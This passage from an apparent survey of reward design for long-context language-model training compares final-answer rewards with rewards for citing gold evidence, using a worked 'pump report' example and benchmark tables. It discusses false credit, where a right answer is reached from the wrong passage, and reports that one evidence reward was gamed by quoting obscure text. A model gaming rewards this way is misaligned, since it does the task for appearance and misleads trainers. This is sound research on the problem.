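The proposition lets the choice of one item depend on the others, but its proof does not hold for every such dependence. The last steps assume that a model which selects one gold item is no more likely to select the rest. Suppose the model selects P37 and V7 with probability 0.025 each, but both together with probability 0.02, because reading the table prompts it to look for later changes. The true gradient for P37 is then 0.02 × 0.975 = 0.0195, which is above the stated upper bound of 0.0006. The bound holds when selections are independent. Chen and colleagues mention that a model may select related passages together when they argue for their added reward.

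A question may also be answerable with only some of the evidence marked as necessary. One of Chen and colleagues' training questions asks why the Mehrikans, a people in a novel, died out despite winning a sea battle. The data mark four passages as necessary, but one of them contains the reference answer's whole explanation of the collapse, namely the climate, the nervous diseases and the fall in population from 90 million to under 12 million. When Gao and Marttinen reused some of this data, they discarded any question for which a single passage supplied over 80% of the benefit of the full set. They measured benefit by how much easier the passages made it for a verifier to predict the correct answer. When partial evidence is enough to answer correctly, a final-answer reward provides more training signal than the all-or-nothing calculation suggests.

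Another assumption is that selecting evidence can be separated from answering. In *LongRLVR*, the model lists the passages it considers relevant before it answers, but it still has access to the whole input, so it can use V7 without listing it. When training rewarded only the final answer, the share of gold passages that the model listed stopped rising. Such a reward does not directly reward a complete list, so the model's reading could have kept improving while its list did not. But answer accuracy on the training data also levelled off, so the list was probably not the only thing that stagnated.

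The strength of the training signal depends mostly on the model's starting skill. The probability of 0.025 applies to random selection, but a pretrained model does not select at random. If it finds each item 60% of the time, the gradient is 0.36 × 0.4 = 0.144 for two needed items and 0.13 × 0.4 = 0.052 for four, neither of which is close to zero. The proposition also treats each item's score as separate, but real models share their parameters across all inputs, so practice on easy questions can improve the search on hard ones. The signal is very weak only when the model starts out poor at the search and has nothing easier to learn from.

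### Answer-only training against its starting point

The clearest way to test a final-answer reward is to compare the trained model with the one it started from. Four studies allow this comparison on LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Study | Model | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After answer-only reinforcement learning |
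|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 31.2 | 32.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 33.0 | 33.2 | 32.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 40.2 | 39.6 | 39.8 |
| Gao and Marttinen | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 38.0 | 38.3 | 38.8 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.7 | 42.2 | 43.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 17.1 | 25.7 | 30.4 |
| | Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.6 | 26.6 | 32.8 |
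| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 40.6 | – | 47.6 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 33.8 | – | 36.3 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 49.4 | – | 54.2 |

In the first two studies, answer-only training changed scores by −0.6 to +2.1 points. With 503 questions, a score near 40% has a standard error of about two points, so none of these changes is clearly different from zero. Gao and Marttinen also tracked Qwen2.5-14B during training and found that the answer-only version improved slowly and leveled off early.

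Chen and colleagues found larger changes on the question-answering part of RULER, but in both directions. LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 62.77 to 67.80 and Qwen2.5-7B-1M from 65.00 to 66.90, while Qwen2.5-14B-1M fell from 75.20 to 73.17. The weak-signal argument does not explain that fall well, because most of it came at 32,000 tokens, the shortest length tested, where the search should be easiest. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data lowered the score further, to 72.23, so the data may have suited this model badly. However, with an added reward for selecting the right passages, the model scored higher than it had before training.

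Yu and colleagues report much bigger improvements. For example, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B rose from 26.64 to 32.84 after training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every response gets the same reward. But the base models, which had no post-training, started below the guessing rate, and the fine-tuned ones started barely above it. Alibaba's released version of Qwen3-8B scores 32.99, so answer-only training mostly brought the model up to the level of ordinary post-training. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, it raised the 8B model's score for tracing variables from 52.0 to 76.6, but the score for multi-step question answering barely changed, from 30.5 to 30.4.

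### When answer rewards were enough

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed early on, in *QwenLong-L1*, that long-context training can succeed with answer rewards alone. They started from two models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. A response earned 1 if its answer matched the reference exactly or a small model judged the two equivalent, and 0 otherwise. The average score on seven document question-answering tests rose from 64.2 to 68.3 for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 65.6 to 70.7 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for about three of the larger model's five points but less than one of the smaller model's four, so most of the smaller model's gain came from reinforcement learning.

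Wan and colleagues made three training choices that each improved the results in their ablations. They first fine-tuned the models on about 5,300 example answers. They then ran reinforcement learning on inputs of up to 20,000 tokens before moving on to 60,000, and they carried over to the second phase the questions that the model had always failed. The example answers and shorter inputs plausibly helped by making the model more likely to find all the evidence early in training, since the gradient vanishes only when that probability is tiny.

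Wan and colleagues also had a model count phrases such as "Let me look through the provided text to find", which they call grounding. These phrases became more frequent as the scores rose. Counting them gives weaker evidence than counting gold passages, because a model can write that it is searching and still pick P12. Supervised fine-tuning also made the phrases more common without a matching gain in scores.

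One of their examples is more persuasive. The question asks for the total cost of issuing $300 million in notes, including the first year's interest at 8%. The correct answer is $32.4 million, which is $8.4 million in discount and expenses plus $24 million in interest. The original model miscalculated the interest because of a sentence about payments twice a year. The trained model also went wrong at first, but it checked its work and corrected the mistake, even though no part of the reward dealt with evidence.

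The successor, *QwenLong-L1.5*, used 14,100 questions instead of 1,600 and raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score by 9.9 points. Its rewards also depended only on answers, but part of the training taught the model to read a long text in pieces and keep notes, so the gain does not come from ordinary single-pass training alone. A smaller experiment is easier to interpret. Plain GRPO raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 52.8 to 56.1. The model's score on CorpusQA, where the evidence is scattered through a large collection of documents and a vanishing signal should have hurt most, rose from 49.4 to 58.8. Drawing equally from each task type and scaling the advantages separately for each type brought the average to 58.6.

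The strongest case for answer rewards is an experiment by Xu and colleagues from June 2026. They used an almost plain GRPO set-up and concentrated on the data, about 14,000 examples of up to 64,000 tokens from eight sources. Some examples require finding a fact worded differently from the question, some require comparing several documents, and others scatter the conditions of a mathematics problem over at least five fragments of a story. Average scores across seven tests rose by 7.2 points for the 4B model, 3.2 for the 8B and 6.4 for the 30B. The 8B model's improvement depended on the choice of data, since training it with the same set-up on Wan and colleagues' 1,600 questions lowered its average from 49.93 to 49.08.

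Xu and colleagues used a filter that probably matters a great deal here. They had a 30-billion-parameter model attempt each question four times, and kept only the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. A question the model gets right half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing this filter. If its success rate is only 0.0006, the rate for random selection in the pump case, the chance is 0.25%. The filter therefore removes most questions on which Proposition 1 predicts almost no signal. Chen and colleagues had removed only the easy questions, so their filter kept any that the model always failed.

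Gao and Marttinen applied a similar filter to two thirds of their data and still gained little, so filtering can't be the whole explanation. Their 30-billion-parameter model is closely related to the one Xu and colleagues trained, but it is the version that answers without a long chain of reasoning. They also limited its responses to 4,096 tokens, while Xu and colleagues allowed 16,000. A longer response lets the model check several places and return to P37 after finding V7, so more responses end up with all the evidence. The two studies also used different data, so comparing them can't show how much the extra reasoning contributed.

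These results weaken the claim that long-context training needs more than a final-answer reward to improve answers. They barely affect the false-credit argument, because the tests score final answers, and a model that took 10 from P12 would pass. The experiments also all used text. In an answer-only run on page images or video, misread print and missed frames can make a response fail even when the model looked in the right place.

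Xu and colleagues tried adding a reward based on a judge model's assessment of whether the reasoning was coherent and combined the retrieved information correctly. After 50 training steps, the 4B model averaged 56.3 with this reward and 57.6 without it. The judge had no list of gold evidence, so it could reward a fluent argument based on the wrong page. A reward that compares the model's selections with gold evidence avoids this weakness, but the evidence has to be marked first.

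## Rewards for finding the right passages

An evidence location reward gives a model credit for identifying the gold evidence, regardless of its final answer. LongRLVR (Chen et al.) adds such a reward to the final-answer reward.

Software first splits each training document into numbered chunks. The model lists the numbers of the chunks it considers useful before it answers, and a program compares the list $Z$ with the gold evidence $G$. Precision is the share of listed chunks that are gold, and recall is the share of gold chunks on the list. A reward for recall alone would teach the model to list everything, so Chen and colleagues use the F-score, a weighted harmonic mean of the two:

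$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

They set $\beta$ to 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. If $h$ is the number of gold chunks on the list, the formula simplifies to

$$F_2 = \frac{5h}{4|G|+|Z|}$$

The pump case has two gold items, so the score is $5h/(8+|Z|)$. Each unneeded item adds 1 to the denominator. If both gold items are included, one extra item lowers the score from 1 to about 0.91, and 78 extra items lower it to about 0.11.

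The total reward adds the F-score to the answer reward in two parts:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{ans}} + \eta F_2 + (1-\eta)\,r_{\text{ans}}F_2$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the model always gets a tenth of the evidence credit and gets the rest only if its answer is right. The total reward is therefore $1 + F_2$ for a right answer and $0.1F_2$ for a wrong one.

| Items listed | Precision | Recall | F-score | Total if answer is right | Total if answer is wrong |
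|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P37, V7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 |
| P37, V7, P12 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.909 | 1.909 | 0.091 |
| P37 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 1.556 | 0.056 |
| All 80 items | 0.025 | 1 | 0.114 | 1.114 | 0.011 |
| P12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A model that copies 10 from P12 still earns 1, ten times as much as a model that lists both gold items and then subtracts wrongly. The added reward doesn't remove this false credit, but it gives more to a correct answer that lists the right evidence. The earlier group of eight responses had one correct answer from P37 and V7, one correct answer from P12, one wrong answer that listed P37, and five wrong answers that listed only I4. The final-answer reward gave both correct responses an advantage of 1.73. With the new reward, the first gets 2.34 and the second 0.89, so the update still reinforces the response that misreads the year, but less than half as strongly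 as the one that subtracts correctly.

The evidence term makes more difference when all eight answers are wrong, because the model then learns nothing from a final-answer reward. With the evidence term, a response that lists P37 earns 0.056, while seven that list nothing useful earn 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the small size of the reward doesn't matter, and that response gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer would get under a final-answer reward. The model can therefore learn to search even from questions it always gets wrong.

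### Why the added term does not vanish

Under a final-answer reward, the push toward one needed item shrinks with the chance that the model has already selected the rest. Chen and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows that a reward for each gold item separately avoids this. It assumes a simpler reward than the F-score, a fixed amount $\alpha_k$ for each gold item $k$ that the model selects. The gradient is again a covariance, and the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances. So for a gold item $j$,

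$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{total}}]}{\partial s_j} = \text{Cov}(r_{\text{ans}}, z_j) + \alpha_j\,p_j(1-p_j) + \sum_{k\in G,\,k\neq j}\alpha_k\,\text{Cov}(z_k,z_j)$$

The middle term is the covariance of $z_j$ with itself, which is its variance, so it does not depend on the rest of the evidence. With random selection at $p = 0.025$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, it equals 0.0024 however many items the question needs, while the final-answer term is 0.0006 for two items and almost zero for four.

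The proof covers the fixed amounts, but Chen and colleagues use the F-score. Training needs the F-score because the fixed amounts would reward a model for listing all 80 items. The conclusion still holds for the F-score in this example. At $\eta = 0.1$, the part of the reward that doesn't depend on the answer contributes about 0.0011 to the gradient when two items are needed and 0.0006 when four are needed.

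The last term can also be negative and offset the others. Suppose a model always lists exactly one gold item, P37 half the time and V7 the other half. The variance is 0.25 and the covariance is −0.25, so they cancel if the reward for each item is equal. The model then earns the same reward whichever item it lists, and training can't reinforce listing both until the model does so at least occasionally. Chen and colleagues' guarantee of a positive signal applies only when the model is no less likely to select one gold item after selecting another.

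### Where the gold chunks come from

Few existing datasets mark the evidence in long documents, so Chen and colleagues had a model write the questions. They collected about 51,000 books, scientific papers and code repositories, each 8,000 to 64,000 tokens long, and split each one into 64 chunks at sentence ends or line breaks. They then grouped chunks with similar content using an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings.

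They picked four clusters per document at random. For each cluster, Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from Alibaba, wrote three candidates, each with a question, an answer and a list of the chunks it judged necessary. The same model rated the candidates from 1 to 10 for clarity, correctness and relevance of the evidence. They added the highest-rated of the twelve candidates to the training set if it scored at least 9, which left 46,000 questions, one per document.

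This procedure can miss relevant evidence, because the model that writes a question works from one cluster and no later step searches the other chunks for evidence that also answers the question or changes the answer. In the pump case, a cluster of equipment tables could contain P37 but not V7. The model might then write the question with 12 as the answer and P37 as the only gold evidence, and training would penalise a response that took the engineer's remark into account. Using one model to both write and judge makes such mistakes harder to catch, because the model may repeat its own misreading.

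Gold lists can also be too long. For the question about the Mehrikans, Chen and colleagues' own explanation uses only three of the four marked passages. A response that lists those three gets 15/19, or 0.79, instead of 1. The chunks are also coarse, at about 125 tokens in the shortest documents and 1,000 in the longest, so listing the right chunk doesn't show that the model found the right sentence in it.

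### Changing one part at a time

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, mostly on Qwen2.5-7B-1M. This model scores 38.6 on LongBench v2 with the full method and 32.4 with answer-only training.

Training on the F-score alone raised the LongBench v2 score quickly at first, even though nothing rewarded correct answers. Learning to find passages therefore helps a model answer questions. The score later fell, probably because this reward also reinforces wrong answers that follow a good list of passages.

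The quality of the questions mattered about as much as any setting. The model scored 38.6 when trained on the best-rated candidate questions, 36.6 on the median ones and 34.8 on the worst-rated. Training with the reward on the worst set still beat answer-only training on the best set, so the reward can help even when the questions and gold lists contain a good deal of error.

Question difficulty also affected the results. Removing only easy questions gave a score of 38.6, compared with 35.8 for removing hard ones and 35.6 for removing none. This fits the argument about failed questions, since a model learns little from the final answer to a hard question but can still learn how to search.

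Scores were best at $\eta = 0.1$. At 0, a wrong answer gets no reward for its evidence, so the signal is too sparse early in training. At 1, the total is $r_{\text{ans}} + F_2$, so a wrong answer with perfect evidence receives as much as a right answer taken from P12. The best $\beta$ was 2. The model listed too little at lower values, and at higher values it listed so much irrelevant text that its later reasoning got worse. Using anywhere from 16 to 128 chunks per document at test time made little difference.

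These comparisons all use LongBench v2, which is also used for one of the main results. The chosen settings did best on that test, so that result is probably a little too high.

### How much the reward adds

Two teams have measured the effect of adding a reward for locating evidence to their own answer-only training. Gao and Marttinen included such a reward as a baseline for a different method, MAVEN. Their reward compares the evidence the model keeps with the gold evidence using the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally.

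| Study | Model | Answer-only, LongBench v2 | With evidence reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32.4 | 36.2 | 3.8 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 32.4 | 38.6 | 6.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 39.8 | 46.5 | 6.7 |
| Gao and Marttinen | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.0 | 1.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-14B | 38.8 | 40.1 | 1.3 |
| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 1.1 |

The same split appears on parts of RULER and on LongReason, a multiple-choice test of reasoning over long texts. Chen and colleagues reported gains of 3.6 to 15.7 points on these tests, while Gao and Marttinen reported gains of 0.7 to 2.2.

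A one-point gain on 503 questions is about five more correct answers, which could be chance for any single model. However, both teams found gains for every model on all three tests, so the effect is fairly certain to be positive. Its size is still uncertain, and the two set-ups differ in many ways.

| | Chen and colleagues | Gao and Marttinen |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 46,000 | 9,000, a third of them from Chen and colleagues' data |
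| Prompts per update | 512 | 16 |
| Evidence score | F2 | F1 |
| Evidence credit tied to a right answer | nine tenths | no such rule described |
| 14B model | version built for a million tokens | standard version, with its window extended afterwards |

The choice of model can't explain the whole gap. Both teams trained LLaMA-3.1-8B, with nearly equal scores before training and after answer-only training, and one gained 3.8 points while the other gained 1.0.

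The amount of training is a more likely cause. With eight responses to each prompt, Chen and colleagues' model learned from about 368,000 responses and Gao and Marttinen's from about 72,000. The mix of questions may matter as much. Gao and Marttinen filtered two thirds of their data to keep questions of moderate difficulty. A final-answer reward already works on these, so an evidence reward has less to add. When Chen and colleagues removed hard questions, their 7B model lost 2.8 points, nearly half of its 6.2-point gain.

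F1 also rewards a model less than F2 does for continuing to search. Suppose the model has listed P37 and considers adding both V7 and P12 because it can't tell which one matters. Adding them raises its score from 0.556 to 0.909 under F2, but only from 0.667 to 0.8 under F1. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' tests, in which a $\beta$ below 2 made the model too cautious.

Gao and Marttinen's evidence reward improved the model's search for evidence. On 150 held-out questions with marked evidence, the model kept substantially more of the gold evidence than it did after answer-only training, but its answers did not improve correspondingly.

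Changing the training data alone can raise scores on the same benchmark by as much as the reward does. In Xu and colleagues' answer-only experiments, a 4B model gained 1.7 points on LongBench v2 from training on the 1,600 questions of *QwenLong-L1*, 2.8 from about 15,000 KeyChain questions and 7.0 from their own mixture. Gains of one to seven points from an evidence reward therefore apply to particular training datasets. Neither team that tested the reward was neutral, since Chen and colleagues were proposing it and Gao and Marttinen were proposing a rival.

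### Scoring quotations without gold evidence

Yu and colleagues object that fixed chunks can split a piece of information, and that listing chunk numbers is an unnatural way to reason. Their method, LongR, needs no marked evidence. The model quotes passages in square brackets as it reasons, and Qwen3-4B, a verifier that doesn't change during training, scores each quotation by how much the input helps predict it.

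The verifier computes its average loss per token on the quotation $s$, first on its own and then with the question $x$ and the document $c$ in front of it:

$$L(s) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_{\text{ver}}(s_t \mid s_{<t}), \qquad r(s) = 1 - \frac{L(s \mid x, c)}{L(s)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the quotation and $\pi_{\text{ver}}$ is the verifier's probability for the next token. If the engineer's words have a loss of 3.0 on their own and 0.3 with the input, the reward is 0.9. An invented quotation that the document makes less likely gets a negative reward. The evidence reward for the whole response is the average over its distinct quotations, or 0 if there are none. Evidence can add at most 1 to the total reward, compared with 2 for a right answer and 1 for correct formatting.

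A verifier that has the document can copy from it, so any passage that is really in the document becomes easy to predict, whether or not it bears on the question. This is a weakness of the reward, because an accurate quotation of an irrelevant passage should also score well.

Yu and colleagues write in their main text that the reward for irrelevant content falls to near zero. They are more careful in their appendix, where they acknowledge that irrelevant quotations receive positive rewards. In one example, a commonplace sentence receives 0.38 and the sentence that answers the question receives 0.91. The commonplace sentence scores lower because the verifier could partly predict it without the document.

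They reply that only the ranking matters, because reinforcement learning compares responses to the same prompt. They tested this with a document containing two facts, each with a random identifier. In every example, the quotation for the first fact scored higher when the question was about that fact, and the order reversed when the question was about the second. They also added irrelevant sentences with rare names, numerical records or specific facts from the document. The relevant quotation always scored higher, by average margins of 0.25, 0.32 and 0.40.

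The reply is partly convincing. A ranking helps only if some response in the group quotes the right passage. If none does, a response with an irrelevant quotation still scores higher than one with no quotation, and the evidence reward pushes the model toward it. The tests also compared the right passage with sentences unrelated to the question. P12 is a harder case because it shares the words "in service" with the question, while the engineer's remark doesn't. The tests don't rule out that the question helps the verifier predict P12 at least as much as V7.

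Averaging also means that the evidence reward doesn't encourage the model to quote all the relevant evidence. A response that quotes only P37 at 0.9 scores the same as one that quotes P37 and V7 at 0.9 each. Under the F-score, adding V7 raises the score from 0.556 to 1.

The model did not start quoting indiscriminately. On needle-in-a-haystack tests, it cited about as many irrelevant passages as the answer-only model, and its reasoning was about as long. Yu and colleagues did see gaming when they rewarded the absolute drop in loss, $L(s) - L(s \mid x, c)$, instead of the relative drop. The model then quoted long-winded or obscure text, which has a high loss to begin with, and the 8B model scored 32.4 on LongBench v2, slightly below answer-only training.

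With the relative reward, the 8B model rose from 32.8 to 36.2 and the 4B model from 30.4 to 35.4. To check whether quoting alone helped, Yu and colleagues also trained an 8B model with the quotation prompt but no evidence reward, and it scored 31.8. On the question-answering part of RULER at 128,000 tokens, the 8B model scored 45.6 with LongR, compared with 30.4 after answer-only training. When the same trained 8B model was tested on LongBench v2 with three random seeds, it scored between 35.8 and 37.8. This range measures variation in answering but not variation between training runs, which could be larger.

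### Training the judge alongside the model

Another way to avoid gold lists is to have a model judge the evidence. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*, with a method they call EAPO. The model being trained must analyse the question, quote its evidence word for word, reason from that evidence and then answer.

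An experiment on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, led to the decision to reward the evidence step. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 63.0% when it received passages chosen by Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 45.0% unaided in the paper's main results. Gemini had seen the correct answers when it chose the passages, so its choices may have revealed some of them. A second result is more convincing. When the model sampled several responses and a judge picked the best evidence, accuracy rose by 9 points. Picking the best reasoning from fixed evidence didn't help, and 96.5% of the sampled sets of reasoning had the same logic and conclusions.

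In training, a reward model reads the evidence from all six responses to a question together and gives each a score from 1 to 5. The program rescales the scores within the group to a range of 0 to 1, and the total reward is

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{evidence}} + 0.6\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

Reading the responses side by side should help with a case like P12. A judge that sees a 2023 figure next to a 2024 table and a later correction has good reason to prefer the later evidence. But the reward model receives the question and the quoted evidence without the document, so it can't check whether the quotations are genuine or whether an unquoted passage changes the answer.

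Every 20 steps, Guan and colleagues retrain the reward model on recent responses, keeping only those that pair high-scoring evidence with a right answer or low-scoring evidence with a wrong one. This filter brings back some false credit. If the reward model gives P12 a high score and the response reaches the correct answer, 10, the response becomes an example of good evidence. The filter also discards a response that gets a high score for quoting P37 and V7 but then subtracts wrongly.

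The retraining still seems to have improved the reward model. Guan and colleagues compared its choices with passages selected in advance and found that it picked the best of six candidates 69% of the time at the start and 74% after 60 steps. With a fixed reward model, the trained model's accuracy on MuSiQue stopped improving after about 50 steps.

| Model | Answer-only, average of eight tests | EAPO |
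|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 53.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 53.1 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 59.2 | 63.1 |

Nearly a quarter of the largest gain, 3.9 points, comes from one small test of structured data, where the scores of 63.0 and 70.4 would correspond to 17 and 19 right answers out of 27. The weight on the evidence reward also has to be chosen carefully, because raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 brought the average back down to 59.2, the same as with no evidence reward.

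Guan and colleagues also measured false credit more directly. They took 100 questions that both the EAPO model and the answer-only model had answered correctly, and asked three reviewers whether the quoted evidence alone was enough to support the answer, without telling them which model had produced each response. The reviewers judged the evidence sufficient for 97.3% of the EAPO responses and 92.6% of the answer-only ones. So about one in 14 of the answer-only model's right answers came with insufficient evidence. The share may be higher on harder questions, since both models got every question in this sample right.

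### Valid evidence missing from the gold set

A gold list can omit valid evidence, because a document can support an answer in more than one place. Suppose P51 in the pump report is a maintenance log that also records the removal of two pumps in November, but the maker of the task marked only P37 and V7. A response that lists P37 and P51 and answers 10 is correct and cites valid evidence, but its F-score is 0.5 and its total reward is 1.5 instead of 2. Chen and colleagues concede that a model may answer correctly from "alternative supporting evidence".

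While the model often fails, the answer reward limits the damage, because a response that uses P51 still earns far more than any wrong answer. Once all eight responses are right, their rewards differ only because of the evidence they list. If seven list P37 and V7 and one lists P37 and P51, that one gets an advantage of −2.65, and the update strongly discourages a perfectly good response.

Because the F-score favors recall, listing P51 along with the gold items lowers it only from 1 to 0.909. A model trained this way will tend to list every passage that might count, which is reasonable when the gold list may be incomplete.

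The omissions in Chen and colleagues' gold lists are probably not random, because each list comes from one cluster of similar chunks. Evidence in a different style, such as a log entry that supports a table, is more likely to fall outside the cluster. A model trained on many such lists could learn to pass over that evidence. Random omissions would only add noise, because the model would have no pattern to learn from them.

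Rewards without gold lists avoid the problem, since Yu and colleagues' verifier and Guan and colleagues' reward model can both give credit for P51. But they can also give credit for passages that don't support the answer, which a correct gold list never does. When training documents are short enough to search in full, it may be better to store several acceptable gold sets for each question and use the highest F-score against any of them. If both pairs were stored, P37 with V7 and P37 with P51 would each score 1.

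## Rewards for finding the right page, image region or moment

A passage number is exact enough for most text. In a scanned report or a recording, the evidence can be one row of a table or half a minute of talk, and whoever designs the reward has to decide how precisely the model must point to it. There are four usual ways to state a location:

- a page or image number, such as P37
- a box on an image, written as the coordinates of two opposite corners, such as a box around one table row on P37
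- a time interval, such as 31:10 to 31:40 in the meeting
- a box at a time, which adds the timestamp of the video frame that the box belongs to

A page number is either on the gold list or not, so trainers can score pages with the same F-scores they use for passages. A predicted image box or time interval almost never matches the gold one exactly, so its score has to measure partial overlap.

### Intersection over union

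The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the size of the part that two regions share divided by the size of everything they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Size means area for boxes and duration for intervals. Hu and colleagues used an IoU threshold for the 70% rule they applied to their video montages. In the pump case, the gold interval is 31:10 to 31:40 and the gold box surrounds the row for installed pumps.

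| Prediction | Shared | Covered together | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31:00 to 32:00 | 30 s | 60 s | 0.5 |
| 31:10 to 31:25 | 15 s | 30 s | 0.5 |
| All of V7 (30:00 to 35:00) | 30 s | 300 s | 0.1 |
| Box on the right row and the row below | 1 row | 2 rows | 0.5 |
| Box on the row below only | 0 | 2 rows | 0 |

The 60-second and 15-second intervals both score 0.5, but the longer one contains the whole remark, and its extra talk matters little to a reader. The shorter one ends halfway through the remark, perhaps before the engineer says that the crew never returned the pumps. The box of double height also scores 0.5, although it includes a wrong row that might list spare pumps and give a different number. Naming V7 is a perfect answer when answers are scored by segment, but the same five minutes score only 0.1 as an interval.

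The same error lowers IoU more on a small target than on a large one. If the row is 20 pixels high and the predicted box sits 5 pixels too low, the score is 15/25, or 0.6. The same error on a table 400 pixels high gives 395/405, or 0.98. Every prediction that misses completely scores 0, so a near miss at 31:45 to 32:15 scores the same as the first half minute of the meeting. IoU alone therefore gives a model no signal that its predictions are getting closer until they overlap the target.

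### Marking every page

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DocR1*, reward a model for identifying the right pages of a document that it receives as page images. The model reasons about the question, writes T or F for every page according to whether the page contains evidence, and then answers. The reward adds three parts:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{evi}}, \qquad r_{\text{evi}} = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}$$

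The format part is 1 or 0. The accuracy part scores how closely the spelling of the answer matches the reference, from 0 to 1. The evidence part is the F1 score of $P$, the pages the model marks T, against $G$, the gold pages. It is 0 if the model writes more or fewer labels than there are pages.

Xiong and colleagues rejected a simpler measure, the share of correct T and F labels, because evidence pages are rare and a model could score well by marking every page F. Applying both measures to the 80 items of the pump case shows how well such a model would score.

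| Items marked T | Correct labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 0 |
| P12 | 96.3% | 0 |
| P37 | 98.8% | 0.667 |
| P37, V7, P12 | 98.8% | 0.8 |
| P37, V7 | 100% | 1 |
| All 80 | 2.5% | 0.049 |

With label accuracy as the reward, finding both gold items would add only 0.025 to what the model gets for marking nothing.

The reward adds its three parts together, so a response can get full evidence credit even if its answer is wrong. This arrangement did worse in Chen and colleagues' text experiments. Comparing spelling is also a poor test for numbers. If the answer were 1,240 and the model wrote 1,250, four of the five characters would match and the accuracy part would be 0.8.

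The training set, EviBench, has 1,300 single-page examples from 13 existing datasets and 3,500 multi-page examples with up to 36 pages each. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the evidence pages. Xiong and colleagues kept an example only if Gemini's answer matched the reference answer, both initially and when Gemini was given its own annotation to check. Both checks compare only the answers, so an annotation that names P12 as the source of the 10 could pass them.

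Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on seven multi-page tests rose from 52.4 to 59.4 after training first on the single pages and then on the longer documents. To measure what the page reward contributes, two more versions were trained on all the data mixed together, one with ordinary GRPO and one with the page reward.

| Test | Images per question | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | With page reward | Gain from page reward |
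|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP-DocVQA | 1–20 | 87.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | −0.6 |
| DUDE | 1–20 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 52.9 | −0.2 |
| SlideVQA | 20 | 70.3 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 0.3 |
| ArxivFullQA | 1–30 | 29.6 | 38.1 | 39.9 | 1.8 |
| MultiHiertt | 3–7 | 19.6 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 0.5 |
| MultiChartQA | 2–3 | 53.1 | 54.3 | 61.5 | 7.3 |
| TATDoc | 1–2 | 54.2 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 4.5 |
| Average | | 52.4 | 56.1 | 58.1 | 1.9 |

Almost 90% of the total gain comes from the two tests with at most three images per question, where there is hardly anything to search. The page reward made almost no difference on the three established tests with up to 20 pages. The prompt for ordinary GRPO also didn't ask for page labels, so the gain on short inputs may come from making the model consider each image in turn rather than from rewarding correct labels.

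After training, the model marked 91.5% of the gold pages on three tests, up from 52.7% before. These figures measure recall, and without a precision figure it is unclear how many wrong pages the model still marks.

When the model listed page numbers instead of labeling every page, it left out relevant pages more often and averaged 57.1 on the seven tests, compared with 59.4 when it labeled every page.

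### An agent that fetches pages

DocR1 needs the whole document in its context window. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-V*, trained an agent that starts from numbered thumbnails of all the pages and loads full-size pages as it needs them. At each of up to eight steps, it can answer, request pages by number, or write a search query that returns up to four unread pages. After reading new pages, it lists the relevant ones and writes a summary that it keeps for later steps. By the paper's estimate, the thumbnails of a 100-page document take about 8,000 tokens, while the full pages would take more than 100,000.

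The program scores the whole sequence of steps, called a trajectory, once at the end:

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{answer}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{evidence}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

The evidence part of the reward is a recall-weighted F-score, with $\beta^2 = 2$, over all the pages the agent listed as relevant at any step. Answers that are counts or dates must match exactly, so one with a wrong digit gets no partial credit.

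The agent reads only documents, so suppose the pump case doesn't include the meeting and the gold evidence is P37 and the maintenance log that records the removal (P51).

| Trajectory | Evidence score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lists P37 and P51, answers 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Lists P12 first, then P37 and P51, answers 10 | 0.857 | 0.957 |
| Lists only P12, answers 10 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Lists P37 and P51, answers 11 | 1 | 0.4 |

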